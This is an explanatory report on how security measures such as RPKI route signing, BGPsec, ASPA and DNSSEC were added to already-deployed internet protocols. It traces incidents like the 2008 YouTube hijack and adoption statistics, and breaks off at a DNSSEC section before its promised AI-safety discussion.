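# Adding security to internet protocols after deployment, and what it implies for AI safety

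## How routing, naming, email and the web worked without security

The internet runs on protocols, which are published rules for the format and order of the messages computers exchange. Four protocols underlie most of what people do online. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to work out the paths data takes between them. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names into numerical addresses, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) moves email, and the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) fetches web pages. All four came into wide use before anyone could check who had sent a message or whether someone had altered it on the way.

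Engineers have spent about thirty years adding those checks to the running network. A retrofit is a security or safety measure added to a system already in wide use. Some retrofits to these four protocols spread to most of the internet, and others stalled. AI developers now face similar work on the protocols that connect AI agents to software tools, on models already in use, and on generated images and video.

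### Four protocols without checks

The internet consists of about a hundred thousand separately run networks, belonging to telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. It had fewer than 500 when operators first deployed BGP, the protocol for routing traffic between networks, according to *Network protocols and their use* (2019), an article from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Through BGP, a network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, and each router picks one of the routes it has received. A BGP router accepts an announcement without proof that the announcing network holds the addresses or that the path exists, so a network that falsely announces someone else's block attracts that block's traffic, which it can then discard, read or alter.

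A network can announce false routes by accident or on purpose. Bellovin's *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* (2004) describes the "AS 7007" incident, in which an internet provider accidentally advertised that it had the best routes to most of the internet. Even after the provider powered down its router, the world's routing tables took more than four hours to settle. Spammers have deliberately announced a block of addresses that wasn't theirs, sent mail from it and then withdrawn the route, so that anyone tracing the mail would find an innocent or non-existent source.

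DNS dates from the mid-1980s. To find the address of bank.example, for instance, a user's device sends a question to a server called a resolver, which the user's internet provider usually runs. The resolver asks the servers responsible for that name, returns the answer and often keeps a copy for later requests. In the basic design, the question and the answer each travel in a single unencrypted packet. APNIC's *Failed expectations* (2023) explains that a client has nothing to check the answer against, so it accepts a false one as genuine. To forge an answer, an attacker has to match the number that the resolver put on its question. In 1989 some resolvers always started counting from zero, so the number was easy to guess. An attacker who gets a false answer into a resolver's stored copies misdirects everyone who relies on that resolver for the name.

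Email is older still. The SMTP standard appeared in August 1982. The sending server connects to the receiving server and gives the sender's name, but the protocol provides no way to check it, so anyone who can open a connection can use any name. Bellovin describes a fraudster who sent fake good news about a company to an investors' newswire, waited for the share price to rise and sold at the peak.

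The web arrived in August 1991 and grew quickly. HTTP was already in broad use when the HTTP/1.0 specification was published in 1996, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with those for AI agents. HTTP has no encryption of its own. A page passes through a series of machines on its way to the browser, and whoever controls one of them, such as a café's wireless router, can read the page or change it. Because the browser displays whatever it receives, that person could change the account number on an invoice or make a login form send the password somewhere else.

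An attacker can also combine these weaknesses by diverting the route to a name server and answering the queries meant for it. The attacker can then direct web and mail traffic to their own machines. In a 1989 paper, Bellovin called the combination of routing and naming attacks potentially catastrophic.

### Why the designers left security out

The early internet was a small, closed network of mostly academic users who had reason to trust one another. Its designers knew about many of the weaknesses. APNIC calls the missing security "a deliberate omission", because the engineers of the 1980s described the Internet Protocol as an experiment in sending data in packets. They expected the wider communications industry to learn from it and build a successor that would deal with hostile users. They were also thinking of the telephone system, whose customers assumed the operator was neutral. An operator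 who cheated users would only drive them away, so few people planned for one.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those then connected. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) describes how this "worm" spread by using a debugging command in the mail program sendmail, overflowing memory in a program for looking up users, guessing passwords, and exploiting lists of "trusted hosts", machines whose users could log in without a password. University staff and students took the program apart, circulated patches, and removed it from most computers within 48 to 72 hours.

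Bucknall and colleagues treat the worm as a turning point because it showed that a growing network could not rely on its members' good behaviour. The worm is weaker evidence about the protocols, because its best-known ways into computers were mistakes in two particular programs, which an operator could patch without anyone else's cooperation.

Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had by that time written most of a paper on a different class of problem. *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, published in April 1989, covered flaws that remain however carefully programmers implement the protocols, and explicitly excluded the worm's bugs. (TCP/IP is the pair of protocols that splits data into packets, addresses them and delivers them in order.) Bellovin showed how an attacker could send false routes, forge DNS answers, fake email and impersonate a trusted machine. Impersonation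 was possible because many computers accepted the source address on a packet as proof of who had sent it. In 2004, Bellovin explained that he had chosen to write about protocol flaws because bugs come and go, but a flaw in a protocol is very hard to fix if the repaired version must still work with everything already installed.

The official response to the worm was cautious. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the internet's technical design, promised mechanisms to make the network more resistant to disruption. But its statement, which Reynolds reproduces, warned that such security might be "extremely expensive" and might do harm if it hindered the free flow of information. For some time, attackers did not make repairing the protocols urgent either. Even in 2004 Bellovin thought buggy code caused most of the internet's security problems, since attackers do not need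 a difficult attack on a protocol when they can easily attack programs. That probably eased the pressure on the people who would have had to pay for the repairs.

### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

Most of the later repairs rest on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps the private key secret but gives the public key to everyone. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key.

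A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a bank's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign a web page, the bank's computer first reduces the page to a short number, called a hash, using a public formula. Say the hash is 2. The computer raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. This remainder is the signature, which the bank sends with the page. The customer's computer cubes 29 to get 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. It then computes the hash of the page it received. If that hash is also 2, the page matches what the holder of the private key signed. If someone has changed the account number on the page, the hash is different, say 5, and the test fails. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and use the factors to work out the private key, so real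 RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The test proves little unless the customer knows that the public key is the bank's. A forger could make his own pair of keys and present the public one as the bank's. To guard against this, a third party called a certificate authority signs a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The browser can check the signature using the authority's public key, which the browser's maker has already supplied. Often the authority vouches for an intermediate company, which then vouches for the bank. The browser follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a key it already holds. This sequence is called a chain of trust.

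Chains of trust can start from many keys or from one. Browsers accept many certificate authorities, and APNIC points out that this makes the web's system only as good as its worst authority. The signed version of DNS starts from a single root key, and each level authenticates the key of the level below, so the root authenticates .org's key and .org authenticates example.org's. This removes the weak authorities but makes the whole system depend on the root key.

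A valid signature shows who signed a message, not whether the signer is honest. Bellovin gives the example of an early fraudulent email from paypa1.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. A signature check would not have caught the fraud, because the message did come from paypa1.com.

For routes and names, the rightful holder also has to sign the data at its origin, so that the signature stays valid however many machines pass the data on. Protecting the connection between two machines is not enough, because the sender may itself have been given false data. Two neighbouring routers can share a secret password to confirm that they are talking to each other, and Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, found that this stops outsiders from inserting or altering messages. It does not stop the legitimate neighbour from passing on a false route. The neighbour, in Bellovin's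 words, "may be deceived rather than dishonest". Bellovin overlooked this himself in 1989, when he praised an MIT system that protected DNS questions and answers in transit. He withdrew the praise in 2004 because the answering server might hold false data.

### Changing a network that nobody owns

The designer of a new system can require signatures from the start. The internet's engineers last had similar power on 1 January 1983, when ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its old communication protocol and left TCP/IP as the only one. Engineers call a switch on a single date a flag day. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a guide from the Internet Architecture Board, describes flag days as impractical or even impossible once many parties must take part. A national telephone monopoly could once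 schedule an upgrade across its whole network, but on the internet each company decides for itself, mostly on commercial grounds.

Old and new versions therefore have to run side by side, and new versions need backward compatibility, the ability to work with old ones. The result is partial deployment, often permanent, in which some parties use the fix and others do not. Operators must maintain both versions, and Thaler adds that the old one may keep spreading in the meantime. Many fixes also have a network effect, meaning that the value of adopting them rises with the number of others who have adopted them. If a fix is worth adopting only after many others have adopted it, each party does best by waiting.

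Security fixes usually add a further difficulty because two groups must act. The publishing side (the holder of an address block, the owner of a domain name or the operator of a website) must sign or declare something that others can check. The checking side, such as a network operator, DNS resolver, mailbox provider or browser, must verify it and act on the result. A domain owner gets nothing from signatures that no resolver checks, and a resolver gets little from checking when few names are signed.

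This gives two measures of progress, which are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of routes, names, domains or connections for which the publishing side has set up the protection. Enforcement means refusing or setting aside what fails the check, rather than only recording the failure.

Suppose the company in the newswire fraud had signed every press release it issued. The fraudster could still send an unsigned forgery, and a newswire that didn't check for signatures would print it. The effect on the share price would be the same if the newswire checked, logged "no valid signature" and printed the story anyway. The signatures protect investors only once an editor rejects unsigned releases in the company's name.

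Rejecting unsigned releases is hard when only some companies sign. The editor can safely refuse an unsigned release if he knows that this company signs everything, but most other companies sign nothing, and their unsigned releases are usually genuine. APNIC sees the same problem in many internet security schemes, because signatures can mark only the good data. Until everyone signs, a missing signature is weak evidence that the data is false.

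Each party that checks for protection needs a rule for what to do when it is missing or broken. The party can fail open, which means letting the traffic through, or fail closed, which means blocking it. Failing closed is safer against attackers, but it also turns honest mistakes into outages. When a major US network operator began checking DNS signatures, nasa.gov had a problem with its key. The operator's resolvers withheld the address, as the design requires, at a time when NASA was attracting a lot of public interest. According to APNIC, the operator had to either turn the checks off again or maintain by hand a list of names whose failures it would ignore.

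Failing open allows a downgrade attack, in which someone forces two parties that both support the secure protocol back to the insecure one. An attacker between a browser and a website can interfere with their opening messages so that each side appears not to support the secure protocol. If both then fall back to the old protocol for compatibility, the attacker can read and alter the traffic. The surest remedy is for at least one side to refuse the old protocol, but that side then cannot communicate with anyone who has not upgraded.

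Few companies can afford to do that alone. The exceptions are gatekeepers, parties that can make others adopt a fix because so many depend on them. For example, if a widely used browser warns visitors that a site is insecure, the site's owner has a new reason to pay for protection, even though the browser maker has no authority over him.

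## BGP: signing routes and rejecting false ones

In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and diverted the site's traffic worldwide for about two hours. Address holders could not yet sign their routes, so other networks had no signatures to check.

### The YouTube hijack, address by address

*YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, gives the timeline. YouTube announced the block 208.65.152.0/22. An IPv4 address, the older of the two types in use, is 32 bits long, and "/22" means that all addresses in the block share their first 22 bits. The remaining 10 bits allow 1,024 addresses, from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. All three addresses of youtube.com began with 208.65.153.

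At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, a block of 256 addresses within YouTube's block of 1,024. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet, where it reached its full spread within two minutes. When two announced blocks contain the same address, routers follow the smaller one, a rule called longest prefix match. YouTube's own route barely changed during the hijack, but any router that had both routes sent the site's visitors to Pakistan.

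YouTube used the same rule to get its traffic back. At 20:07 it announced the identical /24, which split the traffic because routers then chose between the two routes by other criteria, such as the shorter path. At 20:18 it added two /25 blocks of 128 addresses each, which routers that received them preferred to Pakistan Telecom's /24. Few routers did receive them, since most networks ignore blocks smaller than a /24. Of the routers that feed RIPE NCC's collectors, 112 had YouTube's /22 and only 21 had the /25 that contained the site. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW Global withdrew the false routes.

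### How a signed record makes the false route invalid

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a chain of trust for internet addresses. Five regional registries hand out blocks of addresses and sign certificates stating which blocks each holder has. A holder can sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record that lists a block, the number of the network allowed to announce it and, optionally, a maximum length. The maximum length limits how small a piece of the block the network may announce separately.

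To check routes, a network runs a program called a validator, which downloads every ROA from the public repositories, verifies the signatures, and reduces the ROAs to a list of address blocks, network numbers and maximum lengths. The network's routers do no cryptography themselves. They fetch this list and compare each incoming route with it, a step called route origin validation.

*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rules for comparing a route with ROAs. A ROA "covers" a route if the route's block is the same as the ROA's block or lies inside it. A ROA "matches" a route if it covers the route, names the route's origin (the last network on the path), and permits a block of that size. A route is valid if at least one ROA matches it, invalid if some ROA covers it but none matches, and not found if no ROA covers it.

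Suppose YouTube, whose network number is AS36561, had published a ROA for 208.65.152.0/22 with a maximum length of 22.

| Announced block | Last network on the path | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | AS36561 (YouTube) | Valid | Origin and length both match |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | AS17557 (Pakistan Telecom) | Invalid | Wrong origin, and a /24 exceeds the limit of /22 |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | AS36561 (YouTube) | Invalid | Right origin, but a /24 exceeds the limit |
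| 208.65.152.0/22 | AS36561, written in by a forger | Valid | The origin and length match the ROA |
| A block that no ROA covers | Any | Not found | There is nothing to compare it with |

A router that rejects invalid routes would have dropped the Pakistani announcement and kept using the /22. It would also have dropped the /24 that YouTube announced at 20:07 to counter the hijack, unless YouTube had first signed another ROA for that /24.

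Networks that check routes still accept those marked "not found". In early 2026 these made up more than a third of all IPv4 routes, so a network that refused them would cut itself off from much of the internet. Route origin validation therefore fails open when a record is missing. It fails closed when a record contradicts the route, but only at networks that enforce it.

A case much like YouTube's occurred in September 2024, when Brazil ordered internet providers to block X, formerly Twitter. Some providers did this by announcing X's addresses, as Pakistan Telecom had done with YouTube's, and the false routes leaked abroad. Madory (2025) reports in *Routing Security Landscape* that the only false routes in public routing data were for address blocks without ROAs, and that nobody outside Brazil lost access to X. He thinks this is probably because other networks rejected the invalid routes.

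### Why a forged path still passes

A ROA names only the origin, which is the last number in a list that the announcing network fills in. An attacker can put the victim's number at the end and its own just before it, as though the two networks were neighbours (fourth row of the table).

How much traffic this captures depends on the ROA's maximum length. If YouTube's ROA permits nothing smaller than a /22, the forger must compete with the real route by announcing the same /22, and the extra network on the forged path makes many routers less likely to choose it. If the ROA permits a /24, the forger can announce a /24, and any router that receives it will use it instead of the real /22.

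An attacker did this in August 2026 to Softaculous, which makes software for web-hosting companies and keeps its update server on addresses belonging to the German host Hetzner. Madory (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, using data from Kentik, the monitoring company he works for. Hetzner announced the block 162.55.0.0/16, and its ROA allowed announcements as small as a /24. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route for 162.55.80.0/24 appeared with a path ending in "62390 24940". The last number is Hetzner's, and the one before it belongs to NexonHost, a hosting provider where the route probably started. Every validator would have marked the route valid, because the path ended in Hetzner's number and the ROA allowed a /24. Hetzner took nearly 12 hours to respond by announcing the /24 itself, and the false route returned the following evening after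 Hetzner had withdrawn its own.

The attacker used the route to obtain a web certificate. Virtualizor (2026), Softaculous's notice to users of the affected product, explains that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt issued one for the company's domains because its automated ownership check had gone to the attacker's server. Let's Encrypt runs that check from several places around the world to catch hijacks, but no genuine /24 was competing with the false one, so enough of those places reached the attacker's server for the check to pass. The attacker then used the certificate to send a malicious update to a small number of installations.

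Madory argues that a ROA whose maximum length matched the announced route would have limited the false route's spread enough for Let's Encrypt's check to work. Since 2022, the standards have advised against setting a maximum length in most cases. In a similar theft that year, a forger exploited a loose Amazon ROA to steal about $235,000 from users of the cryptocurrency service Celer Bridge, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

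A route leak also passes the check. In a leak, a network forwards a real route to neighbours that should not get it from that network, for instance when a small customer offers one large provider a path to another. The origin is correct, so the route is valid. On 27 June 2024 some users lost access to 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, even though Cloudflare had signed its routes. One network had announced the address 1.1.1.1 as its own, and another had leaked the genuine route to Cloudflare's block. The first announcement was invalid and did harm only where networks accepted it anyway, but no ROA could have exposed the leak.

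### From a 2000 design to 70 per cent of routes

Secure BGP (S-BGP), the first full design for signed routing, dates from 2000 and required networks to sign the whole path. Luciani (2026), in *Beyond Origin Validation*, writes that S-BGP and two rival designs offered stronger guarantees than anything now in use "and went nowhere". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, began work on the narrower RPKI in 2006. The registries started issuing certificates in 2011, and the IETF published the core standard in 2012 and the origin validation standard in 2013. At that point about a dozen internet providers were trying it out, mostly on test networks.

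Half of all IPv4 routes had ROAs by 1 May 2024 (Madory, 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*). The share of valid routes reached 60.3% in February 2026 (Hermoso, 2026, *Routing security in APAC*). By late September it was 70.3% on a slightly different count that also covers the newer IPv6 addresses (IPinfo, 2026, *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*).

Signing became easy before it became common. A holder can run its own repository, but letting the registry host the records is much less work, because the holder then only fills in a form on the registry's website. Signing is also fairly safe, since a correct ROA doesn't affect the holder's traffic. Big content companies and consumer internet providers were the first to sign. In early 2022 only a third of routes had ROAs, but those routes carried more than half the traffic that Kentik measured.

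A ROA is more useful when large carriers reject invalid routes, because those carriers' customers get some of the benefit. Cloudflare announced full support for validation in 2018, and Google and Amazon began validating around 2021. On 1 April 2024 the US carrier Zayo started rejecting invalid routes from its customers. After that, only one of the largest carriers, those that reach the whole internet without paying for transit, still accepted them. Madory found that the average invalid route was visible from 82.5 routers in a public collection at the start of 2022 and from 62.5 in April 2024.

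Indonesia's coverage rose from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026. APNIC (2026), reporting on a conference in Jakarta, describes workshops, social media campaigns, one-to-one approaches and emails telling members that their routes were insecure. It also credits the national internet exchange, where nearly 800 networks swap traffic, for deciding to drop invalid routes. The exchange did this once coverage had reached 89% to 90%, so the outreach probably accounts for most of the rise. Dropping invalid routes also puts no direct pressure on networks that have signed nothing, because their routes count as "not found" rather than invalid. The exchange does put direct pressure on such networks when they want to join, through a separate rule that new members should have valid ROAs.

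Then China signed most of its routes in less than four months. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* puts the country's coverage at 4% in April 2026 and 81% in July, as the number of authorizations from its national registry rose from 2,336 to 95,535. A single ROA accounted for almost 20,000 of those authorizations, nearly all for China Mobile's backbone. IPinfo calculates that China contributed almost 60% of the world's gain in the year to September 2026, counted by addresses. Outside China the share rose by 5.2 percentage points, slightly less than the year before. The jump in the world figure therefore came mainly from one registry and a few very large carriers.

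### How many networks reject invalid routes

Coverage does not measure enforcement. Hermoso compares the 60.3% of routes that were valid in February 2026 with a much lower figure for validation, 26.6% of the vantage points that APNIC tests. In Indonesia, coverage was 90.6% but validation was a little over 22%. She attributes the gap to the different risks of signing and validating. An operator who starts rejecting routes may lose customers' traffic because of someone else's mistake, so many operators sign their own address blocks and put off checking everyone else's.

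That fear has some basis, because most invalid routes are not attacks. Tian and colleagues looked at 3,838 IPv6 blocks with invalid routes on 30 June 2026 and found that for two thirds of them, the same network also announced a larger surrounding block that was not invalid. In most of these cases, the network had presumably announced a piece of its own block that its ROA did not allow it to announce separately.

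Other measurements of validation range upwards from about 5% of networks, partly because they count different things. A network can be safe from an invalid route because it rejects such routes itself or because its provider has already dropped them. A test that only checks whether the network can reach an address in an invalid block cannot distinguish between these cases.

*RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) describes an experiment that uses timing to distinguish networks that check routes themselves from those that depend on a provider's checks. The team controls its own block of addresses and its own ROA repository. It gives one validator a ROA that names the wrong network for the block, and gives every other validator the correct one. Networks that then lose access to the block must depend on that validator, either directly or through a provider. Routers fetch new data every ten minutes by default,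 but not in step with each other, so networks that do their own checking lose access at different times, while networks that depend on a provider lose it when the provider does. When the team did this to the validator of the US provider Comcast, 94 networks lost access at once.

Of 21,827 networks in the study, 2,942 (13%) had protection and only 1,127 (5%) were doing the filtering themselves. But the 5% includes many of the largest carriers, some of which protect hundreds of smaller networks. Counting networks gives a small local provider the same weight as Comcast, so it understates the share of users whom validation protects.

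The measurement methods also have weaknesses. The most quoted figure, that 12.3% of networks fully enforce validation, comes from RoVista, the predecessor of Chung's project. *SoK* (2024), a survey of RPKI research, dates the figure to 2023, though articles from July 2026 still cite it. RoVista sends packets to computers in distant networks and uses changes in a counter on each computer to infer whether it could reach an address in an invalid block. A rival group objected in *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) that the technique produces false positives and works only in networks with enough computers of the right kind. RoVista also depends on real invalid routes that happen to be suitable for testing. According to Chung, the number of such routes has dropped from 40–50 to about five because more networks now filter them out.

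Another approach is to measure how far invalid routes spread. IPinfo found that a typical valid route was visible from 596 of the routers in two public collections, and a typical invalid one from two. This difference overstates the effect of validation, because some invalid routes are internal ones that a network shares with the collections but never meant to spread. Madory therefore leaves out any invalid route visible from fewer than ten routers.

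Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced 169.5 million paths from 1,811 networks towards IPv6 blocks with invalid routes. Fewer than 10% of the traces went only towards the invalid origin when an alternative to the invalid route existed, compared with about a quarter when there was none. So invalid routes still carry traffic, mostly when rejecting them would make the address unreachable. The study also found a case of collateral damage, in which filtering by only some networks on the path harmed traffic that should have been safe. A network can check every route it receives and still lose traffic this way, because it can't control which route the next network uses.

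### Who has not signed

*ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) examined the half of the address space that had no ROAs at the time to find out why each block was unsigned. Some holders had everything in place but hadn't issued the record. The largest share of their blocks was in China and South Korea, at organisations such as China Mobile and Korea Telecom. Within a year, China's registry signed for its carriers in bulk, confirming that the blocks there had been ready to sign. South Korea, where a national registry also controls the process, had coverage of 0.21% in March 2025.

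Other blocks need planning. For example, a block belonging to Allstream, a business telecoms company, contains two smaller blocks that other networks announce, so it needs three ROAs. If Allstream signs the large block first, that ROA covers the smaller blocks but does not match their origins, and their routes immediately become invalid. A company that leased out addresses years ago may not know who is announcing them now.

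The third group of holders had not signed up for RPKI with their registry. Gouda and colleagues list major US federal institutions among the difficult cases, including the Department of Defense's network centre. ARIN, the registry for the United States and Canada, also requires networks to accept a long agreement protecting it against lawsuits before they can check routes against its data, and some providers refuse. Madory saw one consequence in 2024, when two test routes were invalid in the same way but the one with a ROA from ARIN spread slightly further than the one with a ROA from RIPE NCC.

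US policy has relied mainly on encouragement. In May 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, proposed rules on routing security, which would have no force unless it adopted them. In September 2024 the White House published a roadmap recommending RPKI for all US networks. The White House described the technology as mature and attributed slow adoption to poor understanding among decision-makers, low priority and administrative barriers at the registries.

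### Software flaws, wrong records and expired ones

In *RPKI*, Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024) disputed that RPKI was "mature". They counted at least 53 published vulnerabilities in RPKI software. Forty-two let an attacker crash a validator, usually with a malformed record, and three let an attacker write files or run programs on the machine. Each validator project had one to five active programmers. To see how quickly operators install fixes, the researchers set up their own repository and logged the software version of every validator that contacted it. They found that 41.2% of these validators were vulnerable to at least one severe attack that had been public for more than a year.

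Validators also differ in which records they accept as correct. According to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), the RPKI standards run to 50 documents and leave gaps that programmers fill differently. Amazon's certificates once included an optional name field that the standards did not mention. Three of the four main validators ignored the field, but the fourth, Fort, rejected the records. This left more than 6,000 Amazon address blocks unprotected on any network that used Fort.

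An attacker can carry out a downgrade attack by crashing a validator. The routers keep the last list they received for a limited time, which is six minutes on Cisco's default settings and two hours on another common system. After that they treat every route as "not found", so they accept hijacks they would otherwise have rejected as invalid. In *RPKI: Not Perfect But Good Enough*, Schulmann and colleagues say that this fail-open design cannot give adequate security in the long run. But they accept that the alternative is worse for now, because a router that insisted on a valid ROA would lose contact with every signed network whenever its data ran out.

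Taiwan accidentally tested the fail-open design when an outage of several hours caused all its ROAs, which covered more than 98% of its address space, to expire. Madory, who described the episode in early 2025, found no disruption of traffic. Taiwan's routes changed from "valid" to "not found", and networks everywhere kept accepting them. The only drawback was that ROAs could not protect the routes from hijacking during the outage. In signed DNS, by contrast, expired signatures can take names offline.

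An outage of hours was enough because ROAs expire sooner than their written dates suggest. Madory and Snijders explain in *Time's Up! How RPKI ROAs Perpetually Are About to Expire* that validators use a much earlier effective expiration date, which depends on the whole chain of certificates above the ROA. The registry has to keep renewing that chain. APNIC says in *RPKI availability concern* (2025) that its records normally remain valid for at least five days, which would give its engineers more time to repair a failure.

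A wrong ROA does far more damage than a missing one. On 18 March 2025 North Korea received its first ROA, with a maximum prefix length of /22. The country's only internet provider announced four /24 blocks, so all four became invalid. Many international carriers were rejecting them within minutes, according to the Internet Society's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (2025). The outage lasted more than 16 hours, until North Korea published further ROAs that matched its routes.

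In January 2024 an intruder did the same thing to Orange España on purpose. The company's account at RIPE NCC had the password "ripeadmin", which had appeared in a public leak of stolen credentials. The intruder logged in and changed the company's ROAs so that many of its routes became invalid, and one route's visibility fell below 20%. Madory points out that the attack worked only because so many networks now reject invalid routes. As enforcement spreads, a registry account becomes a more valuable target, because whoever controls it can disconnect the network.

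### Protecting the whole path

To stop a forged path, a router has to check more than the last number in it. BGPsec, a 2017 standard, has each network on the path sign the route before passing it on. In the Softaculous case, Hetzner would have signed a statement that it was sending the route for its block to a particular provider. That provider would have added its own signature, naming the next network, and so on along the path. NexonHost could not have forged a path running directly from Hetzner to itself, because Hetzner had never signed a statement naming NexonHost as the next network.

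A network that doesn't support BGPsec strips out the signatures, so the networks after it see an ordinary unsigned route. An early adopter therefore gains almost nothing unless all the networks between it and those it exchanges traffic with adopt BGPsec too. Luciani describes BGPsec as "essentially undeployed". Computing the signatures was once a serious objection, but he says modern routers can handle it. He thinks the main obstacle now is the work of managing keys and records, which is hardest for small networks with few staff.

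Networks that adopt BGPsec may gain little from it while others have not. In 2013, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira simulated attacks on an internet where only some networks had adopted it. The result depended on how routers choose between signed and unsigned routes. Suppose the true route passes through four networks and is signed, while an attacker offers an unsigned route through three. A router that puts security first takes the true route, but one that puts price or path length first takes the false one, and the attack succeeds without breaking any signature. They also surveyed 100 network operators and found that the popular policies did not put security first. Under those policies, path signatures added little protection beyond what origin validation already gave. Luciani concludes that designers should treat partial deployment as normal rather than as a temporary inconvenience.

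Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) takes this approach. A network publishes one signed record in the existing RPKI listing its providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic. Routers don't sign anything, and route announcements don't change. A network checking a route compares each pair of adjacent networks in the path against the published lists and looks for contradictions.

If Hetzner had published such a list before August 2026, Zet.net could have rejected the false route, which it received as NexonHost's transit provider. When a customer sends a route to its provider, every earlier step in the path should also go from customer to provider. According to the path, Hetzner had passed the route to NexonHost, which would not have been on Hetzner's list. Only Hetzner and Zet.net would have had to act, whereas BGPsec needs every network along the path to do so.

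The same test catches many route leaks, because in a leak a customer usually sends one provider's route back up to another provider. Luciani cites an analysis in which adoption by a limited number of well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. But ASPA gives weaker guarantees than BGPsec. A forger can insert one of Hetzner's real providers between Hetzner and itself, and the check may then detect the forgery only if that provider has also published a list. Publishing a list also reveals a company's business relationships, which some companies would rather keep private.

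APNIC (2026) counted 87 networks with ASPA records at the end of 2024 and 556 at the end of 2025, after RIPE NCC had made the records easy to create. ARIN began offering them to all its members in January 2026. By 26 July, 2,229 of the 87,892 networks in the routing table (2.54%) had one, according to Ipregistry. Checking routes against the records is further behind. In January, the IETF's working group hoped to publish the standard in late 2026, and router manufacturers were still building support for it, so most networks cannot yet reject a route that an ASPA record contradicts.

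## DNSSEC: why most domain names remain unsigned

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures to DNS so that a resolver can recognise a forged answer. The first standard dates from 1997, nine years before work on RPKI began. RPKI now covers about 70% of routes, whereas DNSSEC covered about 7% of domain names in 2025, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

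### One lookup, from the root to example.com

The DNS is divided into zones, each controlled by one organisation. The root zone is at the top, .com is below it, and example.com is below .com. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) describes three kinds of record that a signed zone needs.

| Record | What it contains | Where it is for example.com |
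|---|---|---|
| DNSKEY | The zone's public keys | In example.com's own zone |
| RRSIG | A signature on a set of records | Beside the records it covers |
| DS (Delegation Signer) | A hash of the zone's main key | In the parent zone, .com |

Suppose a user wants the address of example.com. The resolver already holds the root's key. It asks a root server where to find .com and receives the names of .com's servers, .com's DS record and the root's signature on that record. After checking the signature, the resolver fetches .com's keys and hashes the main one. If the hash matches the one in the DS record, the key is genuine. The resolver then repeats these steps for example.com, using the DS record that .com's servers provide. Finally, it asks example.com's server for the address and checks the signature on the reply. If any check fails, the resolver returns an error.

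The resolver also uses the DS record to decide whether to expect signatures. When .com has no DS record for a name, its servers return a signed statement that none exists. The resolver then treats the name as unsigned and accepts any answer, so the owner's signatures are useless even if they cover every record in the zone. An attacker can't make a properly signed name look unsigned, because he can't forge .com's signature on that statement.

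Up to four organisations may have to cooperate to put the DS record in place. The DNS host, which runs the name servers for example.com, creates the keys and signs the zone. The registry, which runs the parent zone (for .com, the US company Verisign), usually accepts changes only from registrars, the companies that sell domain names. If the owner bought the name from one company and uses another as DNS host, they have to copy the DS record from the host's website to the registrar, which passes it to the registry. Buying the name through a reseller adds another step.

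People make mistakes when they copy long strings of characters. In 2010, shortly before a press conference where the Internet Society, which promotes DNSSEC, was to announce that it had signed isoc.org, one of Chung's co-authors noticed that the DS record was wrong. The error occurred because someone had dictated the record over the telephone.

### The redesign and the signed root

The IETF published the first DNSSEC standard in January 1997. "And then nothing happened," writes Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, in *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024).

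The early design would not have worked at scale anyway. Each parent zone signed its children's keys directly, so a parent that changed its own key had to sign all its children's keys again and send them the new signatures. For .com, that could have meant contacting the operator of every signed name. APNIC points out that a new root key would have required new keys throughout the signed hierarchy.

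The 2005 redesign solved this with the DS record. The parent keeps a hash of the child's key in its own zone and signs it there. When Verisign changes .com's key, it signs .com's records again, and example.com's host doesn't have to do anything. But the child has to get a DS record into the parent zone at the start, and again whenever it changes its main key. Many owners and hosts later failed to complete this step.

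Until the root was signed, a resolver needed a separately installed key for each signed part of the DNS. *Verisign DNSSEC Deployment Update* (Larson, 2011) reports that Verisign helped sign the root on 15 July 2010 and signed .com on 31 March 2011. In the month before the .com date, Verisign published .com's signatures with the keys deliberately obscured, so that network operators could see whether their equipment handled the longer replies without any risk that a resolver would reject an answer because of a bad signature.

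### Kaminsky's attack and the cheaper fix

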